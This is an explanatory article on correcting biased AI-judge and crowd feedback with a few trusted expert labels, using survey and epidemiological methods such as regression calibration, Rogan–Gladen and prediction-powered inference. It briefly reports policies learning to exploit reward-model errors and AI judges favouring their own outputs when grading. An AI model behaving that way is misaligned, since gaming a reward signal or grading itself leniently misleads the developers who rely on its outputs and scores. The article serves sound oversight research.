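# Correcting biased feedback on AI systems with a small set of trusted labels

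## Why more biased feedback does not help

Developers measure and train AI systems using judgements of their outputs, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two summaries is better, or whether a program is safe to run. Experts are slow and expensive, so most of these judgements come from crowd workers or from an *AI judge*, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Judgements from these sources are *cheap labels*, which are easy to get in bulk but may be wrong. A *trusted label* is a judgement of the same item that we can treat as correct, usually because it comes from an expert or a costly check. Epidemiologists and economists face the same problem in surveys and medical records, and have long used a small set of trusted labels to measure the error in many cheap ones and remove some of it.

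### Scalable oversight

AI researchers discuss the shortage of good judgement under the name *scalable oversight*. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) applies the term to domains where human judgement is "unreliable or expensive", though unreliability and expense are rather different problems.

Trusted labels help when experts can tell good from bad but have time to judge only a few items. Mallen and Belrose give the example of a system that writes complex software. Specialists can find out whether a program has a subtle security hole, but they can't check every program. Trusted labels can't be collected when nobody can grade even one item with confidence. This happens on some research tasks where, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), human approval does not indicate correctness.

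The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this problem under the heading "Systematic human error". Human raters express preferences about the outputs of a model that knows more about the task than they do, and developers then train the model on those preferences. The raters' limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots can each introduce systematic error into the training signal. AISI asks how to design the process so that the model still produces good outputs. It assumes that every output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if it isn't obvious. For instance, a rater who reads a program may not be able to tell whether it will run, but someone who runs it can. Trusted labels are possible wherever such a check exists and someone is willing to pay for it.

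Most of the remedies on AISI's list are meant to improve judgements: weighting raters by their confidence, pooling their answers, letting them discuss, and giving them AI assistance. Some of these may work, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings on 3,957 safety-relevant items that already had reliable reference answers. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of them. When raters could choose among three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, overall accuracy was similar (61.7%), but on the items that Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues do not present this drop as a causal effect, but it is what one would expect if assisted raters adopt the assistant's mistakes, which would replace one systematic error with another.

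*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and limited throughput as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Hiring more raters increases throughput but does not reduce the bias in their judgements.

### From feedback to a trained model

Feedback usually reaches a model in two steps. First, raters, human or AI, compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, and a *reward model* learns from many such choices to score any output. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater would prefer one output to the other. Second, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With human raters, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback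 (RLHF). Raters never see most of the policy's new outputs, so the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes reward models that put too much weight on length and agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness, to unreliable annotators. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the preference for length, independent of content quality, has persisted from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present.

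More feedback helps when its errors are random, because random errors have no preferred direction and tend to cancel out. If raters accidentally pick the wrong output a fifth of the time, the better output still wins about 80% of its comparisons, and with enough comparisons the reward model learns the right order. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a hundred times as many labels make it ten times smaller. *Systematic error*, or bias, favors one direction, so collecting more labels with the same bias doesn't remove it. If raters tend to pick the longer of two equally good outputs, the next ten thousand comparisons will also favor longer outputs, and the reward model will learn that preference more exactly.

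### Three biases of AI judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three biases that researchers still find in AI judges: they favour longer answers, answers in a particular position (mostly the first), and their own answers.

Length is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a longer answer may really be more complete. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to clinicians' questions and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. That figure alone does not show a bias. Comparing judges' preferences with those of humans is a better test, and *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve judges chose the longer response more often than human annotators did. The 2023 paper used a cruder test that lengthened answers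 with repetitive lists. GPT-4 preferred the padded version for 8.7% of 23 answers, and two other judges did so for 91.3%.

Position bias is easier to deal with. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) showed judges the same pairs of answers in reverse order. The weakest judge, a small Qwen3 model, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. But the tester can randomize the order so that each answer benefits from its position about as often as it suffers, which turns a systematic error into a random one.

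No such trick works for a judge's preference for its own output. Ansari and colleagues had eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Telling judges which model wrote each answer changed this by less than a tenth of a place, so hiding that information gives little protection. Because the physicians' review was incomplete, the study compares judges only with other AI judges and cannot show which judge was right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an output failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely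 to wrongly pass it if it was their own.

A common response is to ask several judges and go with the majority. This works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of ten judges correlate and found an average of about 0.21. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for these ten. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is just under five. Three judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they carried only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

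A majority vote does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check AI-written feedback on high-school Python programs in *Beyond Consensus*. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of the 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

### A judge that reports 80% when the truth is 70%

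Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model's outputs are acceptable. The true figure, which the developer does not know, is 70%. An AI judge grades N = 10,000 outputs, a random draw from the *target population*, meaning all the outputs about which the developer wants to draw a conclusion. The judge passes 95% of the good outputs; this share is its *sensitivity*. It also passes 45% of the bad ones, so it correctly fails 55% of them, and that share is its *specificity*. On average the grades come out like this:

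| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Bad outputs | 1,350 | 1,650 | 3,000 |
| All outputs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The judge grades 8,300 outputs correctly, but its mistakes do not cancel out. It wrongly passes 1,350 outputs and wrongly fails only 350, a difference of 1,000, so it overstates the model's quality by ten points. Real judges can be more lenient. A judge that accepted 96% of good outputs and rejected 25% of bad ones, the rough limits in Jain and colleagues' data, would report that about 90% of the outputs are good.

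The developer computes a 95% confidence interval as 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), which runs from 79.2% to 80.8%. This calculation accounts for how much the judge's pass rate would change with another 10,000 outputs, but it treats every grade as correct. With only 50 outputs and the same pass rate, the interval would have run from 69% to 91%, barely including the true 70%. With a million, it would run from 79.9% to 80.1%. Going from 100 labels from the judge to 10,000 reduces the typical total error, random and systematic together, from 10.8 percentage points to 10.0, and adding more labels after that reduces it by almost nothing.

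*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of this with a somewhat stricter judge (sensitivity 90%, specificity 70%). There were 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 outputs per simulation. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few pass rates where the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures balanced out.

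Comparing two models removes only part of the bias. The judge in the example reports 45% plus half the true rate, so if a new version of the model improves from 70% to 80%, the reported figure rises only from 80% to 85%. The judge still ranks the two versions correctly, but only because its error rates are the same for both. Suppose instead that a rival model comes from the judge's own family, that the rival's outputs are also acceptable 70% of the time, and that the judge passes 60% of the rival's bad outputs instead of 45%. The rival then scores 84.5% and appears to lead the original model by 4.5 points. With 10,000 outputs from each model, that lead would be highly statistically significant.

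Experts then grade n = 300 of the 10,000 outputs, again chosen at random. These 300 outputs, which have both the judge's label and a trusted one, form the *validation sample*. In a typical draw, the experts accept 210 and reject 90, while the judge passes 200 of the 210 accepted outputs and 40 of the 90 rejected ones. The experts' grades alone give a pass rate of 70%, plus or minus about five points. This estimate is unbiased, but its interval is too wide for many purposes. The judge's 10,000 grades give a narrow interval around the wrong value. The validation sample makes it possible to measure the judge's mistakes, and corrections such as the difference estimator use that measurement.

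How much the 300 labels are worth depends on the answers to three questions:

- **How many trusted labels are needed?** The validation sample is small, so it measures the judge's error with some random error of its own. A developer has to know whether 300 labels are enough, and whether the judge's grades then add much to what the experts' grades already show.
- **What if the trusted labels are unrepresentative?** In the example chance picked the 300. In practice experts may grade the outputs that are easiest to check, or the ones that users complained about, and the judge may err more or less often on those than on the rest.
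- **Does the correction survive training?** The 10,000 outputs stay the same while the developer measures them. A policy that trains on corrected feedback starts to write different outputs, and the judge's error on the old ones may say little about its error on the new.

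## Diet questionnaires and earnings surveys checked against better records

Researchers who study diet had this problem long before AI developers did. To learn whether eating fat raises the risk of breast cancer, they have to follow many thousands of women for years. They cannot watch what so many women eat, so they ask. In the Nurses' Health Study, 89,538 American nurses aged 34 to 59 with no history of cancer filled in a questionnaire about their usual diet in 1980. *Dietary fat and the risk of breast cancer* (1987) reports 601 cases among them over the next four years.

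*Reproducibility and validity of a semiquantitative food frequency questionnaire* (1985) describes how the researchers tested the reliability of the answers with 173 of the participants. Each woman filled in the 61-item questionnaire twice, about a year apart, and kept a week-long diet record four times during that year. The diet records correspond to the trusted labels (n = 173), and the questionnaire answers correspond to the cheap labels (N = 89,538).

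The questionnaire and the diet records agreed only moderately. After adjustment for total calories, the correlation between the women's records and their second questionnaire ranged from 0.36 for vitamin A from food alone to 0.75 for vitamin C from food and supplements together. Of the women whose records put them in the lowest fifth for a nutrient, 48% were also in the lowest fifth on the questionnaire, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Agreement varied even more for single foods. In *Food-based validation of a dietary questionnaire* (1989), the correlation between the records and the first questionnaire was 0.83 for beer and tea but 0.09 for yellow squash.

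Giving all the nurses the questionnaire again would not have revealed this, because an error that a woman makes both times looks like consistency. A woman's two questionnaires agreed with each other about as well as two separate weeks of her diet records did. Diet records have systematic errors too, as Kipnis, Carroll and colleagues argue, but the derivations below treat them as the truth.

### Attenuation and regression calibration

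Let X be a woman's true fat intake, X* the intake she reports and U the error, so that X* = X + U. In the simplest case, which statisticians call *classical* error, U averages zero and is unrelated to X. Suppose that some health outcome Y rises with true intake along a line of slope β, and that U has nothing to do with Y either. A researcher who has only X* fits a line to Y and X*, and in a large sample gets

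observed slope = Cov(Y, X*) / Var(X*) = Cov(Y, X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)) = β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)).

The error does not change the covariance, but it increases the variance of the reported intakes. The observed slope is therefore the true slope multiplied by λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)), which lies between 0 and 1. This flattening, called *attenuation*, occurs because many of the women who report the most fat eat less than they say, and many who report the least eat more. High and low reporters therefore differ less in what they eat than in what they report, and their health differs less than it would if their reports were accurate.

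Random error in the explanatory variable biases the slope, and adding another 100,000 nurses to the study would not remove that bias. Random error in the outcome Y only makes the slope less precise, and in an average, random error cancels out.

Suppose true fat intake averages 70 grams a day with a variance of 100, and the questionnaire's error has a variance of 150. Then λ = 100 / 250 = 0.4. If each extra gram really raises Y by 0.05, the questionnaire data will show a rise of 0.02 per gram.

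*Regression calibration* uses the validation sample to undo this. Among the women with diet records, the researcher fits a line that predicts true intake from reported intake. Its slope is Cov(X, X*) / Var(X*), which equals λ under classical error. A woman who reports 90 grams has a predicted true intake of 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 78 grams. The researcher replaces the reports with these predictions for everyone in the main study and refits the outcome model, which gives a slope of 0.05. Dividing the observed slope by λ is quicker and gives the same answer, 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05.

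In 1989, Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman adapted the method to logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes such as cancer. Dividing by λ is only an approximation there, but in their simulations it worked well for true odds ratios up to 3. Their confidence intervals also account for the uncertainty in λ, which matters with a validation sample of only 173 women. In the example above, the interval for λ would run from about 0.33 to 0.47. The corrected slope would then range from 0.042 to 0.061, even if the main study were so large that its own slope had no random error.

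The method also requires *non-differential* error, meaning that, given the true value, the error does not help predict the outcome. If women with cancer searched their memories for a cause and recalled more fat than they had eaten, λ would be the wrong correction. This is unlikely because the nurses answered before anyone fell ill. An AI judge that scores outputs from its own model family more leniently makes a differential error when its scores are used to compare models.

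*Correction of logistic regression relative risk estimates and confidence intervals* (1990) applied a version of the method for several mismeasured variables to the breast cancer data. With several such variables, error in one can distort the coefficient of another, so the uncorrected estimates may be too large as well as too small. The results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

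| Relative risk of breast cancer | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Per 25 g of alcohol | 1.33 (1.14–1.55) | 1.62 (1.23–2.12) |
| Per 10 g of saturated fat | 0.94 (0.83–1.06) | 0.84 (0.59–1.20) |

The correction moves the estimate for saturated fat further from a harmful effect, which makes it hard to blame the questionnaire for the lack of a link between fat and breast cancer. A modest harmful effect is still possible, because the upper end of the interval rises from 1.06 to 1.20.

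Both intervals widened roughly in proportion to the estimates. On the logarithmic scale used in logistic regression, the alcohol estimate grew by a factor of about 1.7 and its interval by about 1.8. Regression calibration corrects the estimated size of an effect, but most versions don't make the effect easier to detect. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, mismeasuring an exposure reduces a study's statistical power roughly as much as multiplying its sample size by the square of the correlation between measured and true exposure. If the diet records are exact, 89,538 questionnaires carry about as much information about vitamin C as 50,000 perfect measurements would, and about as much about vitamin A as 11,600.

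With few trusted records, correction can make estimates worse. Nab (2023), in *Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research*, simulated a study of exercise and lean body mass and found that in small samples with large measurement error, regression calibration could give estimates further from the truth, on average, than no correction. Nab also simulated a trial that measured haemoglobin from a finger prick instead of a vein. In that case, a related correction for error in the trial's outcome improved the conclusions with a validation sample of only 15 people.

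### Correcting a rate of yes-or-no answers

Many measurements, including most grades that an AI judge gives, are a yes or a no. The standard correction for a rate of such answers comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. Let p be the true share of people with a disease and q the share who test positive. The positives consist of sick people whom the test detects and healthy people whom it wrongly flags:

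q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p, and solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, then 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy test positive, or 17% of the total. The correction gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%, which is the true share who are sick.

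The denominator measures how much the test result depends on whether a person is sick. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags the sick and the healthy equally often. At 0, the positive rate does not depend on p, and the formula divides by zero. The correction becomes unreliable well before the denominator reaches 0. A test with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 60% has a denominator of 0.10. In the same population, 41% would test positive, and the correction would again return 10%. But if chance raised the positive rate to 43%, the corrected rate would rise to 30%. With the better test, a two-point rise from 17% to 19% would move the corrected rate only to 13%. When sensitivity and specificity are known, the standard error of the corrected rate is √(q(1 − q) / N) divided by the denominator. For 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 points either way with the better test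 and 30 with the worse one.

In practice, nobody knows sensitivity and specificity exactly, and this is often the larger source of uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study against a laboratory assay, the rapid test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 people without it, which gives a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

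The corrected prevalence has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the raw rate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 people without HIV. One of them had a false positive. If none had, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been slightly negative. False positives are the main concern in a mostly healthy population, but nearly all of the 253 people in the validation study had HIV.

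### When the error depends on the truth

An error in a yes-or-no answer cannot be classical, meaning uncorrelated with the true answer. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, a wrong answer is too low when the truth is yes and too high when it is no, so the error is negatively correlated with the true answer. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows for this. For quantities such as income, researchers had usually assumed that errors were uncorrelated with the true value.

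Bound and Krueger checked that assumption against records in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (1989; published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 1991). The Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, asks people each March what they earned in the previous year. Bound and Krueger linked answers about 1976 and 1977 to the payroll reports that employers sent to the Social Security Administration. Their main sample had 2,924 men and 465 women, all heads of households.

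Among people whose full earnings appeared in the records, 12% of the men and 14% of the women reported their earnings to the exact dollar, and over 40% came within 2.5%. Men with high earnings tended to understate them and men with low earnings tended to overstate them, so the errors were not classical but what economists call *mean-reverting*. The correlation between error and true earnings was stronger than −0.4 for men in both years and close to zero for women. Graders who avoid both ends of a scale also make mean-reverting errors.

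This breaks the formula for attenuation. Write C for the covariance between the error and the truth. The factor by which the observed slope shrinks is then

λ = (Var(X) + C) / (Var(X) + Var(U) + 2C).

For men's log earnings in 1977, true earnings had variance Var(X) = 0.529, reporting errors had variance Var(U) = 0.116, and the covariance between them was C = −0.104. The classical formula ignores C and gives 0.529 / 0.645 = 0.82, while the full formula gives 0.425 / 0.437 = 0.97. Reported earnings varied less than true earnings (0.437 against 0.529) because the errors pulled reports toward the middle, whereas classical error always increases the variance.

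An economist who used reported earnings to explain household spending, for example, would have found a slope about 3% too low. Dividing that slope by 0.82, as the classical formula recommends, would have made it 19% too high, a much larger error than leaving it uncorrected.

Bound and Krueger give these factors, which they call reliabilities, for the level of earnings and for the change from one year to the next:

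| Reliability of reported earnings | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 level, assuming classical error | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 1977 level, allowing for mean reversion | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Change from 1976 to 1977, with errors unrelated to the truth | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Change from 1976 to 1977, allowing for mean reversion | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Changes in earnings are measured less reliably than levels because true earnings persist from year to year more than errors do, so subtracting one year from the next removes more of the true variation than of the error. Part of the error still cancelled, because men's errors in the two years had a correlation of 0.40. Observed changes were therefore more reliable than many economists had feared. They had expected mostly noise, which would have been closer to the truth if the errors had been unrelated.

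If the payroll records also contain random mistakes, those mistakes would make survey errors look negatively correlated with true earnings even if they weren't. Bound and Krueger reply that women show almost no such correlation, and they should if record mistakes were the cause, since there is no obvious reason why their records would be better than men's. A more serious problem is that the records stopped at the maximum taxable earnings, $16,500 in 1977, which hid the full earnings of nearly half the men. Bound and Krueger had to infer the missing part by assuming a normal distribution. However, *Measurement Error in Earnings Data in the Health and Retirement Study* later compared older workers' answers with detailed tax records and also found a negative correlation, which supports their result.

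Regression calibration as Rosner and colleagues set it up still works when errors are mean-reverting, because they estimate λ directly, as the slope of the true values on the reported ones in the validation sample. For men in 1977, that slope would have been 0.97. Computing λ from the size of the errors alone fails, because the right correction also depends on how the errors relate to the true values.

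### Correcting without a model of the error

Regression calibration still needs a correct equation for predicting the truth from the report, and it is designed to estimate regression slopes. Lee and Sepanski (1995) and Chen, Hong and Tamer (2005) showed how to use validation data more generally. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, trace current methods for correcting AI-generated measurements to these two papers and to Bound and Krueger.

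This approach treats the true value, X, as missing data. Most quantities that economists estimate solve an equation of the form "the average of m(X, W; θ) is zero", where θ is the quantity to be estimated and W stands for everything else in the survey. For a mean, m is simply X − θ. The main survey lacks X, so the researcher cannot compute m there, but can use the validation sample to estimate the average of m for people with a given report and characteristics. The researcher then substitutes these averages for m for everyone in the main survey and solves for θ. Lee and Sepanski did this with least-squares regressions, for both linear and nonlinear models. Chen, Hong and Tamer let the data determine the shape of the relationship, and allowed the trusted records to come from a separate dataset.

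Suppose that 20% of survey respondents report earnings below a poverty line. In the validation sample, payroll records show that 70% of the people who report earnings below the line are actually below it, as are 5% of those who report earnings above it. The estimated poverty rate is then 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18%. Counting the people whose regression-calibrated earnings fall below the line would underestimate the rate, because predicted earnings are less spread out than true earnings.

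This calculation works even if the errors have a nonzero average or are related to the true values. But the validation sample must be large enough to estimate the distribution of true values at each reported level, and the relationship between true and reported values must be the same in the main survey.

### Internal and external validation samples

An *internal* validation sample consists of people from the study itself, like the 173 nurses. If researchers pick them at random, the relationship between true and reported values in the sample differs from that in the whole study only by chance. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* generally recommends picking people at random over picking extreme cases. Random selection does not prevent bias if many of the people selected then drop out or cannot be matched to their records.

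An *external* validation sample consists of other people, like those in the HIV test study. It is often the only kind available, but the researcher must assume that something carries over from one group to the other. Dell and Rambachan distinguish two such assumptions:

- **Measurement stability:** people with the same true status get the same distribution of reports in both groups. For a yes-or-no test, this means that sensitivity and specificity carry over, as the Rogan–Gladen correction requires.
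- **Outcome stability:** people with the same report have the same distribution of true values in both groups. Regression calibration and the poverty calculation rely on this when their validation data come from elsewhere.

When the true rate differs between the groups, both assumptions can hold only if the measurement is perfect. The choice between them makes a large difference in the HIV data. Most people in the validation study were infected, so 13 of the 44 who tested negative had HIV, while 208 of the 209 who tested positive did. Edwards and colleagues carried over the sensitivity and specificity and got a prevalence of 2.4%. Carrying over the share of infected people at each test result would have given 0.053 × 208/209 + 0.947 × 13/44, or about 33%.

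Diet questionnaires have the same problem. In the earlier example, fat intake had a variance of 100 and λ was 0.4. If the main study covered people with more varied diets, with a variance of 300 and the same reporting errors, its λ would be 300 / 450 = 0.67. The observed slope would be 0.033, and dividing it by the borrowed 0.4 would give 0.083 instead of the true 0.05.

Dell and Rambachan advise researchers to choose a starting assumption based on how the measurement arises. If the truth produces the measurement, as an infection produces a positive test or a fire changes how a field looks from a satellite, they recommend starting from measurement stability. If the measurement merely predicts the truth, as mobile phone records predict how much a household consumes, they recommend starting from outcome stability. Either assumption can fail. In one study they cite, the median share of variation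 that satellite images explained across 115 social and environmental variables fell from 0.44 to 0.22 when the test areas were further from the training areas.

A failure of measurement stability sometimes shows up in the data. If the HIV survey had found clearly fewer positives than the 3.1% expected from false positives alone, the corrected prevalence would have been negative, and the researchers would have known that the borrowed specificity was wrong. A failure of outcome stability can't be detected this way, because the 33% it produces is a possible prevalence. Only trusted tests on people from the survey could show that it is wrong.

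## Grading a model with an AI judge and a few hundred expert labels

The developer in the opening example has 10,000 grades from an AI judge and 300 from experts. The pass rate is 80% by the judge's grades and 70%, plus or minus about five points, by the experts'. The judge also graded the 300 outputs that the experts graded, so the developer can measure its average error on them and subtract that from the 80%. This method, called the *difference estimator*, requires no model of how the judge errs and works for numerical scores as well as pass-or-fail grades.

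### Derivation and variance

Let F be the judge's label for an output and Y the expert's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge's error, F − Y, is 1 when the judge passes a bad output, −1 when it fails a good one, and 0 when it is right. The difference estimator is

corrected pass rate = (average of F over the N outputs) − (average of F − Y over the n expert-graded outputs).

In the validation sample the judge wrongly passed 40 outputs and wrongly failed 10. Its average error is (40 − 10) / 300 = 0.10, and the corrected pass rate is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

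The estimate is unbiased if both sets of outputs are random draws from the target population. The first average then has expected value E[F], and the second has expected value E[F] − E[Y]. Subtracting the second from the first leaves E[Y], the true pass rate. This holds however accurate the judge is, so even a judge that graded at random would give an unbiased, though imprecise, estimate.

The developer has to finalize the judge without using the expert grades that will measure its error. If the developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 300 grades, it will make fewer mistakes on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The developer can avoid this by tuning the prompt on some of the grades and measuring the error on the others.

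If the two averages come from separate draws, their variances add:

variance = Var(F − Y) / n + Var(F) / N.

The judge was wrong on 50 of the 300 outputs, so the average squared error is 0.167, and subtracting 0.10² gives Var(F − Y) = 0.157. Var(F) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance is therefore 0.157 / 300 + 0.16 / 10,000 = 0.00054, so the standard error is √0.00054 = 0.023. (The 300 outputs are among the 10,000, but allowing for the overlap changes only the fourth decimal place.) The expert labels alone have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) = 0.026. Adding the judge's grades narrows the 95% interval from 64.8–75.2% to 65.5–74.5%.

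The gain from 10,000 grades is small because the judge's error varies from one output to the next almost as much as the expert labels do (0.157 against 0.21), so 300 labels measure its average only a little more precisely than they measure the pass rate itself. The size of the judge's bias does not limit the gain, since the correction would exactly remove a constant error of any size.

### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

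Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the formula to a 1976 paper on survey sampling by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. In a typical survey, the predictions come from records that exist for everyone, such as a census, and the trusted values are the answers of the people the survey reached. The N people are the whole population, so only the choice of which n people are reached is random, and the variance is (1 − n/N) × Var(F − Y) / n. This variance formula also applies when a developer wants to know the pass rate of only these 10,000 outputs, and it gives a standard error of 0.0225 instead of 0.0232.

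*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to machine learning, where most people now know it as PPI. The paper states that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator, so Mozer's complaint that researchers in this field have not fully acknowledged the method's origins is a little unfair to it. The paper also extends the correction to regression coefficients and to medians and other quantiles, and it treats the source of the predictions as a black box. Survey statisticians could usually inspect an explicit model to see where its predictions were poor. A developer using an AI judge has to find that out by comparing the judge's errors across groups of expert-graded outputs.

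Such comparisons matter most when the developer wants to rank two models. In the opening example, the judge overstates the original model's score by 10 points and that of an equally good rival from the judge's own family by 14.5. If the developer pools the expert labels, half from each model, and subtracts the average error of 12.25 points from both scores, the rival still appears to lead by 4.5 points. Mozer shows that this bias in the gap always equals the difference between the two models' average errors, so more labels do not reduce it. Correcting each model's score with labels for its own outputs removes the bias.

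### Power tuning

A poor judge can make the difference estimator less precise than the expert labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected pass rate = (average of Y over the n) + λ × (average of F over the N − average of F over the n).

The formula does not use the judge when λ = 0, and it is the difference estimator when λ = 1. Both averages in the bracket estimate E[F], so the bracket has an expected value of zero and any λ chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate.

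The bracket shows whether the validation sample happened to contain unusually many outputs that the judge passes. Suppose the judge passed 249 of the 300 outputs instead of 240, an increase of three percentage points. Of the outputs the judge passes, 83% are good, compared with 17.5% of those it fails. Because these rates differ by about 0.66, the nine extra passes add about six good outputs (9 × 0.66), and the experts' pass rate rises to about 72%. The difference estimator subtracts the full three points and gives 69%, which is too low. A weight of about two-thirds brings the estimate back to 70%.

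To find the best weight exactly, write C for the covariance between F and Y. The variance of the weighted estimate is

Var(Y) / n − 2λC / n + λ² × Var(F) × (1/n + 1/N).

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = C / (Var(F) × (1 + n/N)).

66.5% of outputs pass with both the judge and the expert, so C = 0.665 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.105. The best weight is λ = 0.105 / (0.16 × 1.03) = 0.64, which reduces the standard error to 0.022. In practice the developer has to estimate λ from the validation sample, which here would give 0.65. Estimating λ makes the estimate slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the number of labels grows.

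Without the judge, the developer would need about 440 expert labels to reach a standard error of 0.022, about 140 more than with it. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports a similar gain on a shopping-search benchmark. The goal was to estimate the share of the top four results that were relevant. Human labels for 30 searches gave a standard error of 4.45 points, and adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50.

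Mozer points out that this method also has an older equivalent, the *generalized regression estimator* from survey sampling, in which λ is the slope of a regression of Y on F.

### Comparing the estimators

The Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no tests also applies to AI judges, and Lee and colleagues recommend it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it belongs to the same family as the difference estimator, though the two look quite different. The correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*, and the correction is the weighted formula above with λ = 1/J. The judge in the example has J = 0.95 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.5, so λ = 2. In the sample with nine extra passes, the correction would subtract six points from the experts' 72% and return 66%.

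The variance formula is a parabola in λ with its minimum at the best weight, so any weight more than twice the best one gives a higher variance than ignoring the judge. In the example, this cutoff is 1.27, and Rogan–Gladen's weight is above it while the difference estimator's is below. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for this judge and two others, again with 300 expert labels, 10,000 judged outputs and a true pass rate of 70%. For the lenient judge, it uses the rough limits from Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on Python programs.

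| Estimator | Weight on the judge | Accurate judge (sensitivity 95%, specificity 95%) | Judge in the example (95%, 55%) | Lenient judge (96%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | best λ | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J | 1.5 | 3.9 | 8.1 |

The choice of correction method hardly matters when the judge is accurate. But with the lenient judge, Rogan–Gladen, which is meant to improve on using the expert labels alone, gives an estimate with three times their standard error.

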